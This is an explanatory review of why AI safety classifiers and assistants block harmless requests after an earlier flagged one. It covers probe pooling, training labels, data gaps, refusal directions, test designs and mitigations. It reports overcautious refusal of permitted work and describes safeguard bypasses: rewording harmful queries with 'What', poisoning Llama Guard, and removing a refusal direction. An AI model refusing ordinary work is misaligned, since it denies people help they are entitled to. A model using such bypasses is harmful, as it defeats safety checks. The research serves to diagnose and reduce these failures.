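One model can still refuse far more often than others on the same task. *Behavioral Coherence* (2025) asked several models to complete a survey about abortion stigma as 627 different personas. Llama 3.1 8B refused for 8% to 10% of the personas in each of three runs, while the other models never refused. It refused at least once for 8.1% of White personas and for 75.0% of those whose race was listed as "Other".

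Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, asked two newer models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B, to complete sentences from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. Refusals rose when users said they were Black, but fell almost to zero when the instructions were in African American English or Singlish, the English dialect of Singapore. But the dialect versions were also more casual, with openings such as "Yo", so the informal tone may explain part of the difference.

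Both of those models are small and open, and no published study seems to have repeated the Chargers experiment on a current flagship model. Li and colleagues worried that such biases would matter more once ChatGPT could remember users between conversations. A detail mentioned weeks ago could then affect the response to a borderline request in a new chat.

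## Where the unwanted association comes from

No published experiment has traced a case like the rose grower's to its cause. The four main candidates are how a classifier combines scores from different parts of a conversation, training labels that cover a whole exchange, gaps in the training data, and an assistant's tendency to stay consistent with its own earlier refusal. The evidence for them is uneven, and most of it comes from single requests.

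### Combining the scores of many tokens

An activation probe gives each token a score, but the system must make one decision about the whole text. Pooling combines these scores into one, and it can get the rose question blocked even if the probe scores every word of the question correctly.

Suppose positive scores indicate harm and the system blocks anything above 0. The nerve-agent question has 100 tokens that score +4 each, the refusal has 50 that score 0, and the rose question has 50 that score −3. The mean is

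(100 × 4 + 50 × 0 + 50 × (−3)) / 200 = +1.25

so the system blocks the rose question. It would do the same if it used the maximum, which is +4. If it pooled only the last 50 tokens, the score would be −3 and the user would get an answer.

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) covers six pooling rules. Five of them give a definite answer here.

| Pooling rule | Score in the example | Rose question |
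|---|---|---|
| Mean of all tokens | +1.25 | Blocked |
| Mean weighted towards high scores (softmax) | +3.96 | Blocked |
| Highest single token | +4 | Blocked |
| Highest average over any 16 neighbouring tokens | +4 | Blocked |
| Last token only | −3 | Allowed |

The sixth rule, attention pooling, learns from training how much weight each token should get, so the example can't settle what it would do.

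The rules also differ in how long the carry-over lasts. If the user keeps talking about gardening in tokens that score −3, the mean drops below 0 after 134 of those tokens. The maximum stays at +4 however long the conversation goes on.

Engineers still have a good reason to use a maximum. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) recommends it for long inputs, where an average might hide a short harmful passage. The attention-weighted probes that the maximum replaced had flagged too much on such inputs. But a maximum can also pick up a single old question in a long chat.

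A few sensitive terms from biology or chemistry can make a probe flag harmless text, a problem that He, Sel and colleagues (2026) examined in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*. Earlier probes did this even after training on plenty of harmless scientific text, so the researchers also attribute the mistake to pooling. They point out that the usual softmax weighting works much like a maximum. Their alternative averages the eight highest-scoring windows of 16 tokens and, during training, penalises isolated spikes in harmless exchanges. With false positives held at 1%, it caught about 36% more harmful exchanges than strong earlier probes.

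This protects someone who happens to use one alarming word, but it wouldn't help the rose grower. A 100-token question about nerve agents contains 85 overlapping 16-token windows, so the eight highest would all score +4. He and colleagues also say their probe still struggles with long professional conversations full of technical terms.

A running average behaves differently. Cunningham and colleagues use one when their probe monitors a reply, and He and colleagues, who do the same, give each new score a weight of 10%:

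new average = 0.1 × newest score + 0.9 × old average

In the example, this average falls from +4 to almost 0 during the refusal and is below 0 within three tokens of the start of the rose question. By then the nerve-agent question has almost no influence on it. This helps only if the system uses the current value. If it rescans the chat from the beginning and blocks whenever the average crossed the threshold at any point, the old peak can still trigger a block.

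A badly chosen threshold can produce the same symptoms as bad pooling. One detector in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* accumulates a risk score over a conversation. With a threshold of 0.018, chosen on another set of conversations, it flagged all 120 harmless chats in a sample. With thresholds of 0.643 and 0.994, chosen on two versions of a new test set, it flagged none of about 1,000.

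The worked example also treats each token's score as fixed, but in a real model, earlier text alters the activations of later tokens. The rose question might score −3 in a fresh chat and +1 after the nerve-agent question, in which case even the last-token rule would block it. That rule did best in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), which tested probes in 20 subject areas on texts of up to 512 tokens. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.952, compared with 0.885 for the maximum and 0.853 for the mean of all tokens. The choice of pooling rule therefore matters a lot, but even the best rule in that test doesn't isolate the latest request.

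Pooling is therefore an inferred cause. The arithmetic holds for any system that pools over the whole conversation in one of these ways, but no experiment has shown a deployed system blocking a harmless request for this reason. The explanation also applies mainly to probes. A guard model that answers "safe" or "unsafe" computes its verdict from the end of the text, and its attention weights determine how much the earlier question contributes.

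### One label for a whole exchange

If the rose question's own tokens score higher after a question about nerve agents, the cause may be how the classifier was trained. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on exchanges that each had a single label for harm, with no indication of which part was harmful. Yet the probe has to score every token so that it can stop a reply midway.

They illustrate the difficulty with two exchanges that open with the same text. One goes on to something harmful and is labelled 1, while the other stays harmless and is labelled 0. If every token counted equally, training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the shared opening, even though nothing in it is harmful.

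Their solution has two parts. They first average the probe's scores over the latest 16 tokens, so that one odd token can't flag an exchange. Then they give each position a weight that depends on its averaged score, z̄:

wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ / τ) / Σ exp(z̄ₛ / τ)

The sum runs over all positions in the exchange, and τ, which is set to 1, controls how sharply the weights favour high scores. The training loss is the weighted sum of the penalties for wrong predictions at each position. A position that scores +4 gets about 1,100 times the weight of one that scores −3. The probe can therefore give a harmless opening a low score while adding almost nothing to the loss, even in an exchange labelled harmful. In a harmless exchange, a confident false alarm gets a large weight and a heavy penalty.

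The same formula gives some protection to a harmless ending because it ignores order. Suppose the conversation about nerve agents and roses is labelled "harmful" in the training set. With equal weights, the rose question would make up a quarter of the training signal, all of it training the classifier towards "harmful". With the scores from the earlier example, its share is about 0.05%, ignoring the few positions where the 16-token average spans two parts.

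That protection has limits. At the start of training, the probe can't yet tell the parts apart, so all the scores are similar and the rose question gets about a quarter of the weight. The label also doesn't mark the rose question as harmless. The probe has to learn that from other conversations, and if none of them included an earlier question about nerve agents, what it learns may not generalize to this one.

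Cunningham and colleagues tested each part of the method by removing it, using about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work they had kept out of the training data. Every version had the same refusal rate. The version with neither averaging nor weighting missed the most attacks. Adding either one helped, and using both worked best. Windows of around 16 tokens did better than much shorter or longer ones.

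They also tried training the probe on the highest probability of harm it had given so far, which can never fall. Under that rule, the rose question would score at least as high as the nerve-agent question before it. The probe trained this way let more attacks through than the one trained with the weighted loss. One possible reason they give is that the probe then learns only from the highest-scoring position.

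These tests measured missed attacks, so they don't show how the probe treats a harmless turn after a harmful one. The method's purpose also makes that case difficult. A flag is supposed to stop the rest of a reply, because the rest of a weapons recipe is no safer than the beginning. A new question from the user may be harmless, but a label for the whole exchange doesn't mark where the harmful part ended.

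The probe's labels came from another classifier, built on Claude Sonnet 4, which gave each exchange a probability of harm. Any spurious association in that classifier could pass to the probe, although labels from Anthropic's synthetic data worked about as well. Anthropic's documented use of whole-exchange labels is only a plausible cause, because nobody has compared a probe trained on them with one trained on a separate label for each turn.

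### Conversations missing from the training data

A classifier can also learn to rely on earlier messages because they usually predict whether the last one is harmful. Suppose a training set has 1,000 conversations with a harmful request before the last message, and in 980 of them the last message is harmful too. A classifier that answers "unsafe" whenever an earlier message was harmful will be right on 98% of these conversations without reading the last message. Training penalizes this shortcut only on the other 20, where the user changed the subject.

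Such an imbalance is likely if the harmful conversations come from attackers, who tend to keep trying, and the harmless ones come from chats with every flagged turn removed. Researchers remove chats with flagged turns from test sets, as in *SafeDream*, but that doesn't prove companies do the same with training data.

A training set with no conversations can have a different gap. He and colleagues trained their chemistry probe on single-turn queries. A probe trained that way has had no chance to learn that an earlier harmful request predicts a later one, or to learn to discount the earlier request.

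The best demonstration of this sort of shortcut comes from models that read images as well as text. In *Safety Mirage*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) studied LLaVA-v1.5-7B, an open model that other researchers had trained to refuse harmful requests. In the training data, more than 80% of the safe queries began with "What" and only unsafe queries began with "Share", though neither word has much to do with harm.

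The model had learned both cues. It refused nearly all the original harmful queries, but when the researchers reworded them to begin with "What", 29% succeeded on the first attempt. The success rate passed 50% with three or more rewordings and approached 90% as the number grew. Rewordings that didn't start with "What" remained ineffective, which is good evidence that the word itself made the difference. The model also refused harmless questions when they began with "Share".

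Chen and colleagues then tried removing harmful knowledge from the model without teaching it which queries to refuse. This reduced unnecessary refusals by more than 84% in the best case. The result supports their diagnosis, since a model that never learns to match queries with refusals has less chance to learn a misleading cue.

Their experiment concerns model refusals, and the cue is a word in the current request. But guard models can learn irrelevant cues too. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found that Llama Guard 4 learned to flag harmless inputs by their format or topic when about 1% of its training data paired that format or topic with the "unsafe" label. An earlier request for a nerve agent is a much more natural cue than an opening word or a file format, because it often does help predict what comes next.

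Researchers have shown that safety training can create shortcuts, but it is only an inference that "something earlier was harmful" is one of them. He et al. also found that adding harmless scientific text did not stop the false alarms, which is evidence against blaming the data alone. However, that text taught the probe about harmless uses of alarming words, not about people who ask for something alarming and then change the subject.

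### Consistency with an earlier refusal

The assistant might decline the rose question because it has just declined something else. Jordan's experiments suggest that an earlier refusal can make some models less likely to answer borderline requests. When this happens, the first refusal may have left the model in an internal state that makes another one more likely. Other models became more likely to answer after an earlier refusal.

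Researchers have found something like a switch for refusals. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models. For each one, they averaged the activations on harmful instructions and on harmless ones, then subtracted:

r = average on harmful instructions − average on harmless instructions

The result is a list of numbers that the researchers call the refusal direction. When they added it to a model's activations, the model refused harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. When they removed the direction, the models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests.

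Arditi and colleagues showed that artificially adding r to a model's activations at every token can cause a refusal. They worked with single instructions, so they did not show that refusing one request shifts the activations for a later one along r. If a refused question about nerve agents did shift the activations for the rose question in this way, the assistant might refuse the rose question too.

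A later paper, *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026), compared two kinds of refusal in two small models. One direction was still enough to control refusals that come from safety training, though several different directions worked about equally well. For refusals unrelated to safety, even five directions together didn't give reliable control. In one example of this second kind, a model instructed to refuse everything declines to explain the difference between nuclear fission and fusion.

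The fission example may be closer to the rose grower's case, since the question is harmless and the model refuses it because of other text. If so, a researcher who measured only the safety direction could find nothing unusual and wrongly conclude that the earlier refusal had no effect.

A refusal signal also doesn't guarantee a refusal. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, found that the outcome also depends on the persona, or character, the model has adopted. In two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, later stages of processing could suppress a refusal that earlier stages had prepared. An earlier exchange might therefore change both the strength of the signal and how likely the model is to act on it. That could help explain why Jordan's results went in both directions, but nobody has tested it.

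Consistency is only a plausible explanation for the rose grower's case. It also doesn't directly explain a block by a classifier. A guard model may read the assistant's refusal, but it has made none of its own to be consistent with. The explanation applies more closely to a probe, which reads the assistant's activations, because anything that pushes these towards refusal could also raise the probe's score.

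When a classifier blocks replies, it could also lead the assistant to refuse. When the guard model that Miah and colleagues tested flags a reply, their system replaces it with a generic refusal. If that text stays in the conversation, the assistant's history will include an extra refusal at the next turn, even if the guard model was wrong.

### Observations that would separate the causes

The most useful evidence would be the rose question's own token scores, with and without the earlier exchange. If they stay at −3 while the overall score is above the threshold, pooling is the cause. If they rise, the cause is either how the model represents the rose question after reading the earlier text or what the classifier learned to do with that representation. This is easy to check with a probe like the one in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026),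 which scores every token before averaging, so researchers can colour each word by its score.

Most people outside the company see only the verdict, but they can still change the conversation and look for a pattern.

| Change to the conversation | Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Add harmless text after the refusal | The block wears off | Averaging, or less attention to the old request |
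| Add harmless text after the refusal | The block persists | A maximum, or a stored flag |
| Delete the old request and the refusal | The block persists | A stored flag, or an error unrelated to history |
| Replace only the refusal with a neutral reply | The block or refusal disappears | The refusal itself |

Whole-exchange labels are harder to separate from gaps in the data, since either could raise the rose question's token scores. Adding conversations in which a harmful request precedes a harmless one, then retraining, could strengthen the association if each conversation still has only one label, because the new ones will probably count as harmful. A fair comparison would need a separate label for each turn. One classifier would train on the original conversations and another on the enlarged set, both with turn labels. If the first already allowed the rose question, whole-exchange labels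 would be the likelier cause, and if only the second did, the gap in the data would be.

Researchers with access to the training data could look for the gap directly. In *UNMASK* (2026), a language model proposes patterns that recur in a classifier's training texts but aren't necessary for the task. Each pattern comes with a true-or-false test that a computer can run on any text, and the method then uses edited texts to check whether the pattern affects the classifier. "An earlier turn contains a refusal" could be one such pattern. If nearly every matching conversation were labelled "unsafe", training would have strongly favoured a classifier that used the pattern.

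DeVilling's experiment with ChatGPT shows how little one can infer about the cause from the verdicts alone. He reasons that a strict stored flag should have blocked every image, so the few that got through suggest a filter that reread the earlier messages. He also argues that success depended on the subject of the image, because no kitchen got through, but his results include one that did. He saw no sign of a flag on his account, since each new conversation started normally. He suggests distinguishing a rereading filter from a flag on the conversation by varying the conversation's length or sending requests in parallel.

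## How to test for carry-over from earlier requests

To show that an earlier request caused a later block, a researcher has to keep the later request the same and change only what came before it. DeVilling's ChatGPT experiment came close to this, but it had no control for the photograph itself. A better test would use several kinds of history, and anyone who can run an open guard model could do it with a few thousand classifications.

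### One request, five histories

The researcher collects a large set of plainly harmless requests, such as the rose question, and gives each one to the classifier five times.

| Version | What comes before the rose question |
|---|---|
| Fresh chat | Nothing |
| Harmless history | A question about train times and its answer |
| Flagged history | The nerve-agent question and the refusal |
| Flagged history without the refusal | The nerve-agent question and a neutral reply |
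| Related flagged history | A question about poisoning a neighbour's roses and the refusal |

The most important comparison is between the flagged history and the harmless one. Both put an unrelated exchange before the rose question, so a difference in the verdicts should come from the flagged material. Comparing the flagged history with a fresh chat isn't enough, because any earlier exchange might change the verdict. (An unrelated harmless question is the version that Jordan's experiment on assistants lacked.)

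The other versions help explain the result. Comparing the harmless history with the fresh chat shows the effect of having any earlier exchange. Replacing the refusal with a neutral reply shows whether the refusal itself has an effect or only the question that led to it. The related history shows how much more strongly the classifier reacts when the earlier and later requests share a subject, though some of that reaction may be justified.

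The histories being compared should be about the same length, because extra text can change a guard model's verdict whatever it contains. A refusal often takes two sentences, while an answer about trains could fill a page. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) checked for an effect of length by replaying recorded conversations with the assistant's earlier replies replaced by the word "Acknowledged", used either once or often enough to match the original word count. In 264 conversations, the short version raised average task scores by 0.069 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the long version by 0.068, so shorter histories didn't explain the gain. The tasks were things like coding and maths, so a guard model would need its own check.

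"Acknowledged" would be a bad neutral reply because it could look like consent after a question about nerve agents. Something like "This reply is unavailable" is safer. Deleting the reply causes a different problem, since many chat formats are designed for the user and the assistant to take turns.

Before starting, the researcher should confirm that the classifier flags the nerve-agent question when it appears alone and allows the one about trains. The researcher should also check that the "unrelated" pairs are unrelated. A question about garden pesticides, for example, would be a poor choice after one about nerve agents. When testing an exchange classifier, the researcher should also keep the reply to the rose question the same in all five versions.

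Testing a live product is harder. The company may store flags, so the researcher needs separate accounts for the flagged and harmless versions. The researcher also needs permission to send hundreds of alarming questions, and should count classifier blocks and model refusals separately.

### Requests that the classifier should block

A classifier that always answers "safe" would get a perfect score on the test so far, because no history could change its verdict. The researcher therefore also has to put harmful requests through the same five versions and count how many the classifier catches.

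Models can differ widely in how often they flag harmless requests and how often they miss harmful ones. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested several language models on the same harmless and harmful items from seven public test sets. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% of the harmless items and missed 54% of the harmful ones. If a model already flags 85% of harmless requests, putting a nerve-agent question before them can add few false alarms, so the model could appear to have very little carry-over.

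The test also needs some requests that are harmful only because of an earlier turn. Without them, a classifier that reads only the latest message could catch every openly harmful request and show no carry-over, yet still miss "How long does it take to work?" after the question about slipping someone a sedative. The test should pair each of these requests with a history that makes the same words harmless, such as the question about aspirin. A good classifier changes its verdict between those two histories and keeps the same verdict on the rose question.

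### Three measures of change

The flip rate, which She and colleagues used for retrieved documents, doesn't require anyone to know the correct verdict. But it doesn't distinguish 28 new flags from 14 new flags and 14 removed ones. For harmless requests, the researcher should also report the signed change in false positives:

flip rate = (new flags + removed flags) / number of requests

signed change = (new flags − removed flags) / number of requests

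The third measure is the change in the classifier's score, which can reveal a shift too small to alter any verdict. For a guard model, the gap between the "unsafe" and "safe" logits is a better scale than the probability. On the logit scale, a rise in probability from 0.001 to 0.01 covers a third of the distance from 0.001 to a threshold of 0.5, though the same rise looks negligible on the probability scale. With requests as innocent as the rose question, the score may be the only measure that reveals a shift.

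Verdicts can also change by chance. Li and colleagues took the edit with the largest effect in each of 60 conversations and ran it three times, with the assistant's randomness setting at zero. Only 43 of the 60 edits had the same kind of effect every time. A guard model that writes a single word should be steadier than an assistant writing whole replies, but the researcher can check this by running the fresh-chat version twice and treating any flips between the two runs as noise.

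### A worked example

Suppose a classifier judges 1,000 harmless requests. It flags 10 of them in a fresh chat and 34 after an unrelated flagged question, including 8 that it flags both times.

| | Flagged after the flagged history | Allowed after the flagged history | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged in a fresh chat | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Allowed in a fresh chat | 26 | 964 | 990 |
| Total | 34 | 966 | 1,000 |

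There are 26 new flags and 2 removed ones, so the flip rate is 28 in 1,000 (2.8%), and false positives rise by a net 24 in 1,000 (2.4 percentage points).

An exact paired test, known as McNemar's test, shows whether this could be luck. It ignores the 972 requests whose verdicts stayed the same. If the history had no effect, each of the other 28 would be equally likely to change in either direction, like the toss of a coin. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 26 to 2 is

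p = 2 × (1 + 28 + 378) / 2²⁸ ≈ 0.000003

where 1, 28 and 378 are the numbers of ways in which none, one or two of the 28 changes could be removals. The 2 in front covers equally uneven splits in the opposite direction.

This result shows that the history changes the classifier's decisions, but not that the flagged material in it is the cause. Suppose the classifier flags 15 of the requests when they follow the question about trains, and 12 of those 15 when they follow the nerve-agent question. Replacing the harmless history with the flagged one then adds 22 flags and removes 3, a rise of 1.9 points (p ≈ 0.0002). The other 0.5 points of the original rise come from having any earlier exchange, even a harmless one.

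The size of the rise also helps identify the cause. A classifier that was flagging the earlier request again would flag nearly all 1,000 requests. If it flags only 34, it is probably judging the new request, with the earlier one influencing the result.

A thousand requests may be too few to detect rarer mistakes. If five requests gain a flag and none lose one, p = 0.06, which most researchers would not count as clear evidence. A real rise of half a percentage point in the flag rate could therefore easily go unnoticed.

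The calculation also assumes 1,000 different requests. A researcher who instead puts ten different flagged questions before each of 100 requests also gets 1,000 results, but they are not independent. If a request about killing weeds is close to the threshold, the classifier may flag it after all ten questions, and a few such requests could make the evidence for carry-over look much stronger than it is.

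A standard formula gives the number of independent results that these are worth:

effective number = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here N is the number of results, m is the number per request, and ρ measures how similar the results for one request are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With N = 1,000, m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the effective number of results is only about 180.

The researcher can account for this by resampling whole requests, a method called a cluster bootstrap. A computer draws 100 requests at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and keeps all the results for each draw. It calculates the rise in false positives, then repeats the process 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the calculated rises give a range for the true rise. Jordan used this method and found that precision depended on the number of requests, not on how often each one was repeated.

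The same problem affects the histories. If every rose question follows the same nerve-agent question, the result may apply only to that nerve-agent question. A good test uses many flagged questions on different subjects and resamples them too.

### What an overall flag rate hides

A company could have a serious carry-over problem without seeing it in its total flag rate. Suppose 0.2% of harmless requests come after a flagged one, and the system wrongly blocks 10% of those because of the history. Out of a million harmless requests, 2,000 follow a flag and the system blocks 200 of them:

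0.2% × 10% = 0.02%

If the false-positive rate was 0.10% before, it is now 0.12%. Nobody would notice that rise, although the system blocks one in ten harmless requests from people in the rose grower's position.

Ordinary variation could easily hide a change that small. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured 20 kinds of misbehaviour in OpenAI's models over several releases. For a typical kind, the rate varied more during one release than between that release and the next. They measured the models' behaviour, not classifier blocks, but a company's block rate presumably also varies as users and their questions change. Testers can address this by reporting false positives separately for requests that follow a flag.

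### Finding cues that nobody suspected

The five histories test for effects the researcher already suspects. A classifier might also react to something nobody has thought of, such as an unusually long first message. Researchers can search for such cues with the method in *UNMASK*, in which a language model proposes patterns and code checks texts for them.

The language model proposes patterns in the training texts without access to their labels. A statistical test then finds the patterns that occur with one label more often than chance would explain, correcting for the large number of patterns tested. The method repeats the test on held-out texts. In one dataset, this narrowed 625 proposed patterns to ten.

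A pattern in the training data doesn't prove that the classifier uses it. The next step is therefore to check whether the classifier still tends to give the label that usually goes with the pattern to texts that contain the pattern but have a different correct label. If it does, a language model rewrites some of the texts to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. Code confirms that the pattern is gone, and another language model checks the meaning. If the classifier's probability for the usual label falls reliably, the conclusion is that the classifier uses the pattern. In a check of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 had kept the correct label.

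The researchers tried this on BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models that they had trained as classifiers. One task was to decide whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six. For example, when the rewriting removed words that the two sentences shared, the predicted probability that one followed from the other fell by about 15 points.

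The second task, detecting toxic online comments, is closer to what a safety classifier does. Both models used all ten patterns, most of which were mentions of religion, race or sexual orientation. Removing such terms lowered the predicted probability that a comment was toxic by more than 40 percentage points. The researchers then retrained BERT's final layer on examples balanced for these patterns. Its accuracy on the group of comments it handled worst rose from 59% to 72%.

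The ten patterns also included insults such as "idiot", which a toxicity classifier should react to. The method can show that a classifier uses a pattern, but a person has to decide whether it should. When patterns occur together, rewriting the text to remove one also removes the others, which can exaggerate the effect of each.

Still, the test doesn't confirm every pattern. On film reviews, it identified words associated with good or bad ratings but gave no evidence that BERT relied on any particular one.

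A test for carry-over would rewrite the earlier turns and leave the final request unchanged. The search might find refusals, because in a dataset comparing assistants' replies, it found that apologetic refusals were strongly linked to which reply counted as better.

No one seems to have used the method on a guard model that reads conversations. It misses anything that a line of code can't check, such as tone or general subject, which matters because a guard model might well associate a whole subject with harm. It also needs the classifier's training data. Outsiders rarely have this, but they could try using public conversations, with the classifier's verdicts in place of the original labels.

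### Replaying real conversations with a turn removed

Researchers may write test conversations that are tidier than real ones. A company can avoid this by using its own logs. Williams and colleagues did this to predict how new models would behave after release. They took about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply.

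They didn't remove any turns or test a classifier, but a company could adapt the method to test for carry-over. It would find harmless requests that came after a flagged one, replace the flagged question and its refusal with a harmless exchange of the same length, and run the classifier on both versions. As a control, it would also replace exchanges that were already harmless. If verdicts changed only when a flagged exchange was replaced, that exchange would be the likely cause.

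Replaying conversations through a classifier should be easier than replaying an assistant, because the classifier only has to score existing text. The biggest errors in the OpenAI study came mostly from differences between the test setup and the live product. In the worst case, the predicted rate of one misbehaviour was about a twentieth of the real rate. A company testing a classifier should therefore first run the unedited conversations and check that the verdicts match the live system's.

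The company also has to replay conversations that the system allowed. If it replays only blocked ones, verdicts can change only from blocked to allowed, so random variation will look like an improvement. Li and colleagues faced this problem when they replaced one assistant reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 63.7% of these, at least one replacement improved the result. But they tried about six replacements per conversation, so some of the improvements may have been due to chance.

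A replay also keeps the user's later messages the same, although a real user might have written something else if there had been no refusal. "Try again" makes no sense once the refused question is removed, so the company should choose later requests that make sense on their own. The logs also show only part of the harm, since some people give up or open a new chat after the first block.

Random sampling would waste most of the effort because, with the figures used earlier, only 2,000 in a million harmless requests would follow a flag. The company can pick more of those requests and then weight the result by 0.2% to estimate the effect on all traffic. Williams and colleagues suggest the same remedy for failures too rare to show up in an ordinary sample.

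Outsiders can replay public chats instead, with some loss of accuracy. The OpenAI researchers' predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44 when they used WildChat, which dates from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75 when they used recent company data.

### What existing benchmarks cannot show

Most public tests of guard models consist of single prompts, so they can't detect carry-over from earlier requests. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* compares guard models on 7,232 prompts from three public test sets. Where a guard model's template had a space for the assistant's reply, the testers left it empty. Two guard models could get identical scores on this test even if only one would block the rose question after a question about nerve agents. Artificial Analysis wants future tests to cover conversations with several turns.

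Hu's seven test sets include some dialogues and some prompts paired with replies, but Hu never tests the same item with different earlier turns. According to Jordan, the standard test sets for harmful requests and overcautious refusals also label each prompt on its own.

A few tests use conversations. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) measures how often an assistant refuses unnecessarily across 30 scenarios of 20 prompts each. The assistant receives the current prompt and up to four of its own recent replies, but not the user's earlier prompts, so the history could contain a refusal without the request that caused it. The prompts in each scenario are also related, so the test can't isolate the effect of unrelated history.

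Other multi-turn tests don't cover the rose grower's case. The later turns in the test by Zheng and colleagues were mostly about the original request, and *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* excluded chats with unsafe keywords.

The single-prompt sets can still supply the final requests for a better test. XSTest, one of the three sets that Artificial Analysis used, has 250 safe prompts with alarming words and 200 harmful prompts. Running each prompt with five histories would take 2,250 classifications. ToxicChat, another of the three, could supply more than 4,000 ordinary requests that people have labelled harmless.

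## How to reduce carry-over and still detect misuse spread over several turns

Developers could retrain the classifier, score each new request separately from the conversation, or change what happens after a flag. Each method is meant to let earlier messages help interpret a new request without getting it blocked. Nobody seems to have tested any of these methods on a harmless request that follows an unrelated flagged one, so the evidence comes from related experiments and worked examples.

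### Training on harmless follow-ups

If a classifier's training data lacks conversations where someone asks about nerve agents and then about roses, the developer can add some and label the rose question "safe". The developer also needs to include conversations where the history makes the last message harmful, because adding only the first kind could teach the classifier to ignore the history altogether.

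| Earlier request | Last message | Label for the last message |
|---|---|---|
| Making a nerve agent | How do I prune a rose bush? | Safe |
| Making a nerve agent | Please answer my previous question. | Unsafe |
| Slipping someone a sedative | How long does it take to work? | Unsafe |
| Taking an aspirin | How long does it take to work? | Safe |

The nerve-agent question appears with both labels, and so does "How long does it take to work?" A classifier that uses only the history or only the last message will mislabel some of these examples. Researchers call these counterfactual pairs, because changing one thing changes the correct label.

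Developers have used this method to stop guard models from relying on alarming words. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an open guard model whose training data pairs each kind of harm with a harmless counterpart that has the same subject and vocabulary but a different intent. If every training prompt containing "chlorine gas" were unsafe, the model could learn to flag the phrase. But these pairs don't vary the earlier conversation, so the model could still learn to treat a request as harmful because the previous one was.

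In *SafetyPairs* (2025), small image classifiers trained on 2 to 32 images per category also did better on new images when the training set included safe versions of the unsafe ones. *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025) reports a 12% gain over ordinary training for bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, measured on the group of photographs that the classifier handled worst. Counterfactual examples can therefore make a classifier rely less on an irrelevant feature such as the background, but an earlier request is sometimes relevant to the next one.

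*When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) found that guard models can also err in the opposite direction. In two training sets, replies to harmful prompts were almost always labelled "unharmful" if they contained refusal phrases, and guard models learned to treat the phrases themselves as a sign of safety. The refusal in the rose grower's chat might make some guard models more lenient. The researchers reduced the problem by suppressing a few of a model's internal components, without retraining the whole model, and it still recognised real refusals almost as well. The same repair might work for carry-over if someone could find the components responsible.

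Chen and colleagues tried removing harmful knowledge from an assistant that reads images. This is less promising for a classifier, which needs knowledge of nerve agents, for example, to detect requests for them.

Miah and colleagues already have training data in a suitable format. They split each conversation into one example per user turn and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 assess each example separately, so a harmless turn can have its own label. They also included 600 harmless conversations on sensitive subjects, each made by taking a harmless prompt that sounds alarming and writing up to three earlier turns that lead to it. The earlier turns were therefore related to the last one, and the method did not require any conversation to change subject after a refused request.

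A language model could write the missing conversations. Zheng and colleagues instruct a simulated user to switch to a related subject without repeating the refused question. A developer would need to ask for an unrelated subject instead.

Another approach is to train guard models on compressed versions of conversations, as in *Defensive M2S* (2026). The paper suggests that compression may filter out superficial word patterns, but it doesn't measure this effect. If the compressed version keeps the nerve-agent question, the classifier can still associate it with the rose question.

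The new training data could also make the classifier miss harm. In the earlier example of 980 harmful endings and 20 harmless ones, adding 960 harmless endings would make the numbers equal. But if the new endings included borderline messages, the classifier might learn that an earlier harmful request is no evidence of harm in a later message. In the earlier calculation, that would lower the borderline message's estimated risk from 38% back to 3%.

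A developer can reduce this danger by adding only plainly harmless endings and keeping borderline messages in realistic proportions. It is uncertain whether a small guard model can learn such a fine distinction. A tester could check that the model hasn't just memorised a few subjects by pairing each final request with five different refused requests, as Jordan did.

Training of this kind could stop a classifier from flagging an old request again or letting it distort the judgement of a new one. It can't help if the system blocks requests because of a flag stored on the account.

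### Scoring the request and the conversation separately

A classifier with one score has to use it for both the latest request and the conversation as a whole. A system could instead calculate r, the risk of answering the latest request, and c, the risk shown by the conversation's direction. It could then use a rule such as

block if r ≥ 0.5, or if r ≥ 0.1 and c ≥ 0.5

Suppose the rose question has r = 0.02 and c = 0.99. The system allows it, because a high conversation score can't block a request by itself. The system would block a borderline request with r = 0.2 in the same conversation, but allow that request in an ordinary one.

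Whether separate scoring helps depends on how the system combines the scores. It would not help with a simple average, which would give the rose question 0.505, still above 0.5.

This rule would miss a harmful project if the final message scored below 0.1. The developer could lower that limit, but would then block more harmless requests in suspicious conversations. Calculating r also raises the original problem again, because the full history may distort r and the latest message alone may not be enough to calculate it.

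### A score that builds up over the conversation

*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (July 2026) describes a conversation score that runs alongside a filter for individual messages. It uses three signals:

- drift, which is how far the subject has moved from the start of the conversation
- disclosure, which is how much sensitive information the assistant has given about people, organisations and places
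- falling refusals, which is whether the assistant has been refusing less often over the last six turns

The simplest version adds them with fixed weights:

risk = 0.35 × drift + 0.45 × disclosure + 0.20 × falling refusals

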